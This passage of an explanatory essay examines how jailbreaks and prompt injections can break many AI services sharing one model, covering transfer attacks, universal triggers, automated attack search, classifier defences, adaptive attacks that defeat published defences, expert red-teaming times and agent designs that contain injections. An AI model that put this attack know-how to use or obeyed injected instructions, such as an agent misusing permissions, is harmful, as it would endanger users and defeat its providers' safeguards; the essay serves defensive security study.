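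Automated search also weakens the protection that diversity provides. In the ten-service example, an attacker needs about 28 attacks if the weaknesses are independent, instead of 10. That is a serious obstacle if a person has to write each attack, but it may not be if a program can produce hundreds overnight. Automation could therefore cause many services to fail together even if they share no weakness.

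| | Access the attacker needs | What the services must have in common | When repair is too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A public model that resembles the target, and a way to send inputs to the target | A widely used target model, or a weakness that several models share | Providers block individual attacks but leave the weakness in place |
| Universal trigger | A way to put the same input in front of many services | A response to the same fixed input | The trigger spreads before providers recognise and block it |
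| Automated search | Many queries to each target, or its weights | Nothing, if the search can attack each service separately | The search finds new attacks faster than providers can fix them |

These conditions can also offset one another. A provider that quickly blocks a fixed trigger limits the harm even if thousands of services use its model. A transfer attack may keep working on a rarely used model for months and still affect few people.

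### What the critics get right

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm is less harmful than many scholars believe. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 hiring model. They mainly respond to the objection that a shared hiring algorithm would leave more people without work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. Once the top candidate has taken a job, the candidate ranked second may become the next firm's first choice.

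This reply works because candidates compete for a fixed number of jobs, so a shared hiring algorithm need not increase the number of people without work. Attacks have no similar limit, because breaking one service does not protect the next. A shared weakness can therefore increase the number of services that fail at once.

Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of "gaming", where applicants raise their scores without becoming better candidates, is more relevant to attacks. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game. They reply that even if firms used many algorithms, applicants could still concentrate on one firm's, and that averaging the scores of several algorithms would make gaming harder. For attacks, averaging helps only if the models fail in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve nearly identical networks, which mostly failed in the same ways.

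Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that problems may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. This is a strong point in favour of a shared closed model, because its provider can look for attacks across all the services that use it, and one repair can protect them all. If the services used ten models from ten providers, each provider would have to find and fix the weaknesses in its own model.

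However, a repair protects only the services that receive it. According to Geer and colleagues, the Slammer worm spread six months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Many ordinary users did not understand patches or care to install them, and operators of critical systems could not risk untested updates. Companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model may face a similar problem, since they may have to repeat any fine-tuning on the repaired version.

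Economic models also offer some reassurance, but they address a different problem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or act selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related result in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing freely. Firms in these models can seek out independent information when that is profitable. But a company may have little reason to pay for a different AI model if the benefit is a lower chance that everyone fails together and most of it goes to others.

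In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) raised practical objections to the argument he had helped to make seven years earlier. Computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and updates, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. AI services that share a model can likewise have different filters, instructions and tools. Diversity is also expensive, and a company may find it easier to protect one system well than two.

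Schneier adds that two systems are little better than one, which fits a persistent attacker much better than a single attack. In the ten-service example, splitting the services equally between two unrelated models cuts the chance that a single attack breaks all ten from 10% to 1%. But an attacker who keeps trying would need only about 15 attacks on average to break both models, compared with 10 for a single model.

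He also argues that diversity can make a network less secure, because an attacker may need to break only its weakest part. If all ten services can open the same customer database, breaking one is enough to steal the data. The chance of breaking at least one is 65% if their weaknesses are independent and 10% if they share the same weakness. Diversity helps when the main danger is losing every service at once, but can make things worse when losing any one service is enough to cause the harm.

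Most of the evidence that attacks transfer between companies' models, from Zou and colleagues to the agent competitions, comes from controlled tests. These tests show that one input can break several models, but not how often such an attack would disrupt many working services at once. Warnings of this kind are hard to judge from the record so far, as the debate over Windows shows. eWEEK's *Beware the Windows Monoculture*, written before the release of Windows Vista, noted that the massive cascading failures predicted in 2003 had not yet happened. But a few years without a rare event are weak evidence about its risk, since an event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 59% chance of not happening in five years.

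## What lowers the risk, and how is that tested?

To defend against transfer, developers have to make models fail on different inputs. Defences against universal triggers have to detect harmful requests or harmful answers regardless of the surrounding text. Automated search can produce a new attack after every fix, so fast testing and repair matter more against it. Developers can also limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds, which helps no matter how the attacker found it.

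### Training models to fail differently

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained small image classifiers together so that an attack on one would rarely work on the others. They altered a picture slightly until one classifier represented it like a picture of another class, then trained the other classifiers to label the altered picture correctly. Each classifier learned to ignore the fragile features that fooled the others. It could still keep fragile features of its own, so the group lost less accuracy on ordinary pictures than it would have with adversarial training.

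In a group of three classifiers, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that broke one also broke another, compared with 60% to 70% under one earlier method. A second earlier method trained the classifiers to have dissimilar gradients, but more than 80% of attacks still carried over between two of its three classifiers.

That last result is puzzling because Demontis and colleagues had tied transfer to the angle between gradients. *TRS* (2021) attributes this to the way the gradient in many networks turns sharply as the input changes, so two models can have perpendicular gradients at the original picture and still have decision boundaries that lie close together. *TRS* proves that dissimilar gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. But smoothness also strengthens the guarantee that models with similar gradients will share attacks,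 so smoothing alone could increase transfer.

The researchers tested this on small photographs, using white-box attacks that changed each colour value by up to 1% of its range. A group of models trained only for dissimilar gradients classified none of the attacked pictures correctly. A group also trained for smoothness got 50.5% right, and one trained with *DVERGE* got 37.1%. When the permitted change doubled, these figures fell to 15.1% and 10.5%. Giving the models different weaknesses does not remove those weaknesses, and an attacker with all the weights can build one attack against the whole group.

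Both methods also require one developer to train all the models together. Competing companies do not do this, but their models often share data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person, and found that it depends on where the errors come from.

If a rare group is missing from the data, every model may fail on its members, and training more models will not help. If the group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a sample of m people contains none of its members is (1 − p)^m. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, this chance is 37% with a sample of 1,000 and falls to 1% with a sample of about 4,600.

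If the errors come from random choices during training, retraining on the same data can help. Let q be the chance that one model fails on a given person. Let ρ be the chance that two models trained with the same random choices but on different samples disagree about that person. For most samples, the chance that k models all fail is then at most (2q + √ρ)^k. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the limit for three models is 0.8%.

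These results concern ordinary errors. An attacker looks for the rare inputs on which every model fails, so a low average rate of joint failure is little protection. The results do suggest that buying models from several companies gives less diversity than it seems to if they were all trained on much the same text.

### Classifiers for prompts and answers

A prompt-universal trigger must leave the harmful request intact, and a successful attack must produce a harmful answer, so a provider can look for the harmful content and ignore the trigger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. One language model checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. Both were trained on synthetic examples that a third model wrote to match a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

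Sharma and colleagues also set a standard for testing. They define a universal jailbreak as a method that gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a field. The wording may change from question to question, so the term covers more than fixed triggers. They reason that an untrained person who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

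Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's ordinary traffic than the model alone, and required 23.7% more computation. It also blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, that test was automated, which makes it easier to pass than weeks of attack by people who can adapt.

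Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that, in later testing, some harmful answers looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together, then reduced the computation needed by screening traffic in stages. In the final version, a simple formula applied to the model's own activations screens all conversations and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier.

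The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Costs are for the safeguards only, relative to the older system.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
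| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activations, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, and refusing one request in 2,000 is much better than flagging one ordinary prompt in ten, as the perplexity filters did. The gain in robustness is less certain. Even if the final version were no stronger than the first, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. The three newer systems combined had less than half the first system's rate of high-risk attacks. This is better evidence, but the questions and rewards changed between tests. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

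The final version benefits from the same kind of diversity as *DVERGE*. The activation screen and the separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks.

### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of published attacks. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 published attacks but only half of new ones. The measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who writes new attacks needs only two tries on average. The gap between success rates on published and new attacks can be large because the defence may have been trained on the same collection, and because the published attacks were written to beat older models without the defence.

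In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, choosing an attack to suit each one and putting substantial resources into it. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

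| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions to the model | 3 | 95% or more for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, which the algorithm from *Claudini* also broke, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in a competition. As a group, they succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

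These results show that the defences can fail, but not how hard it would be for a real attacker to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their search against filters used each filter's confidence score, which a provider could hide. They accept that filters are useful against unskilled attackers. The 12 defences they tested did not include Anthropic's classifiers or any design that restricts an agent's permissions.

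### How long does an expert need?

Even if every system can be broken, testers can measure how much work it takes to break one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI had found one in every system it had tested. The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, the earlier one took 10 minutes to break with a method that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new method.

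Progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from the 2025 agent competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the improvement to companies' efforts on safeguards.

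Tests in 2026 gave similarly mixed results. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's safety report, AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 costing less than an estimated $14,000. Of the four models tested, the least secure cost less than a hundredth as much to break as the most secure.

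The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible, because OpenAI says it fixed the attacks that AISI reported, and the testers may have differed in skill and access. Both measures depend on the testers and their tools as well as the model. Seven hours is how long one team took with the tools it had, and better tools can shorten that time. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

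### Retesting and repair

Measurements of how much time experts need for a successful attack go out of date as attack tools improve, including agents that write attack algorithms, so a provider has to repeat the tests after release. It also has to repeat them after each repair, using both the reported attack and new ones, and try ordinary requests to check whether the repair has made the service less useful.

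According to CybersecAsia, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic quickly restored the model with an updated classifier, which Anthropic says blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases. This figure does not cover attacks written after the update.

Testers also need access to the system that customers use. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's findings, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking the result. In Anthropic's invitation-only test of its early classifiers, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the error.

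### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Besides using these measures to prevent attacks, the developer of an agent can assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what they can do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a document and send the summary to Anna. One part of the system makes a plan from the user's request alone, before anything opens the document, and fixes Anna as the recipient. A second part reads the document but cannot use any tools. Instructions hidden in the document may corrupt the summary, but they cannot change the recipient, because ordinary software enforces the plan.

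This protection works equally well whether the injection fools the model 1% of the time or every time, so a better search does not help the attacker get past it. It also limits the harm from a monoculture, because an injection that fools ten agents built on one model can steal files only through those with permission to send them.

Some useful tasks need the freedom that this design removes. An agent cannot carry out "do whatever my manager's email asks" if nothing in an email may change its plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a system of this kind that completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Asking the user to approve risky actions restores some of the lost freedom, but if one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user has to approve 9,999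 legitimate requests for each attack and may stop reading them.

Such designs do little against jailbreaks, where the harm comes from the answer itself. They also don't stop a fooled agent from misusing a permission it needs, for instance by sending Anna a false summary.

### Should weights and attacks be public?

Releasing a model's weights gives attackers a surrogate for any product built on it, and the experiments with fine-tuned language models showed how well attacks on a base model can transfer to versions fine-tuned from it. AISI says users can also cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals and switch off its filters. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable closed models gain time, because the same abilities become cheaper to reproduce every year.

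Defenders also depend on public weights for research that outsiders can't do on a closed service. Meade and colleagues needed models with no hidden filters to show that GCG's triggers often fail to transfer. Ben-Tov and colleagues needed the activations of open models to find out how suffixes suppress refusals and to test a way of weakening those suffixes.

Whether to publish attacks is similarly disputed. AISI used a publicly known method on the system it broke in 10 minutes, and *Claudini*'s agent did much better with a library of published algorithms than without one. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, one of its authors combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

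But the developers of those models could have used the same techniques before release. Sharma and colleagues used descriptions of known jailbreaks to generate training examples for their classifiers, so published attacks improved a defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their methods would have been more dangerous, because companies would keep relying on defences that only appear to work.

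The case for publication is strongest when the affected provider can repair the weakness first, as with a closed model. Zou and colleagues shared their findings with companies before publishing, and AI Frontiers calls for better channels for such reports. Researchers can also publish how an attack works and how often it succeeds but withhold the working attack text. Delaying publication helps less with open-weight models, since many copies will never receive the repair. Developers also can't recall released weights, so they have to judge beforehand what the model could do with its safeguards removed.
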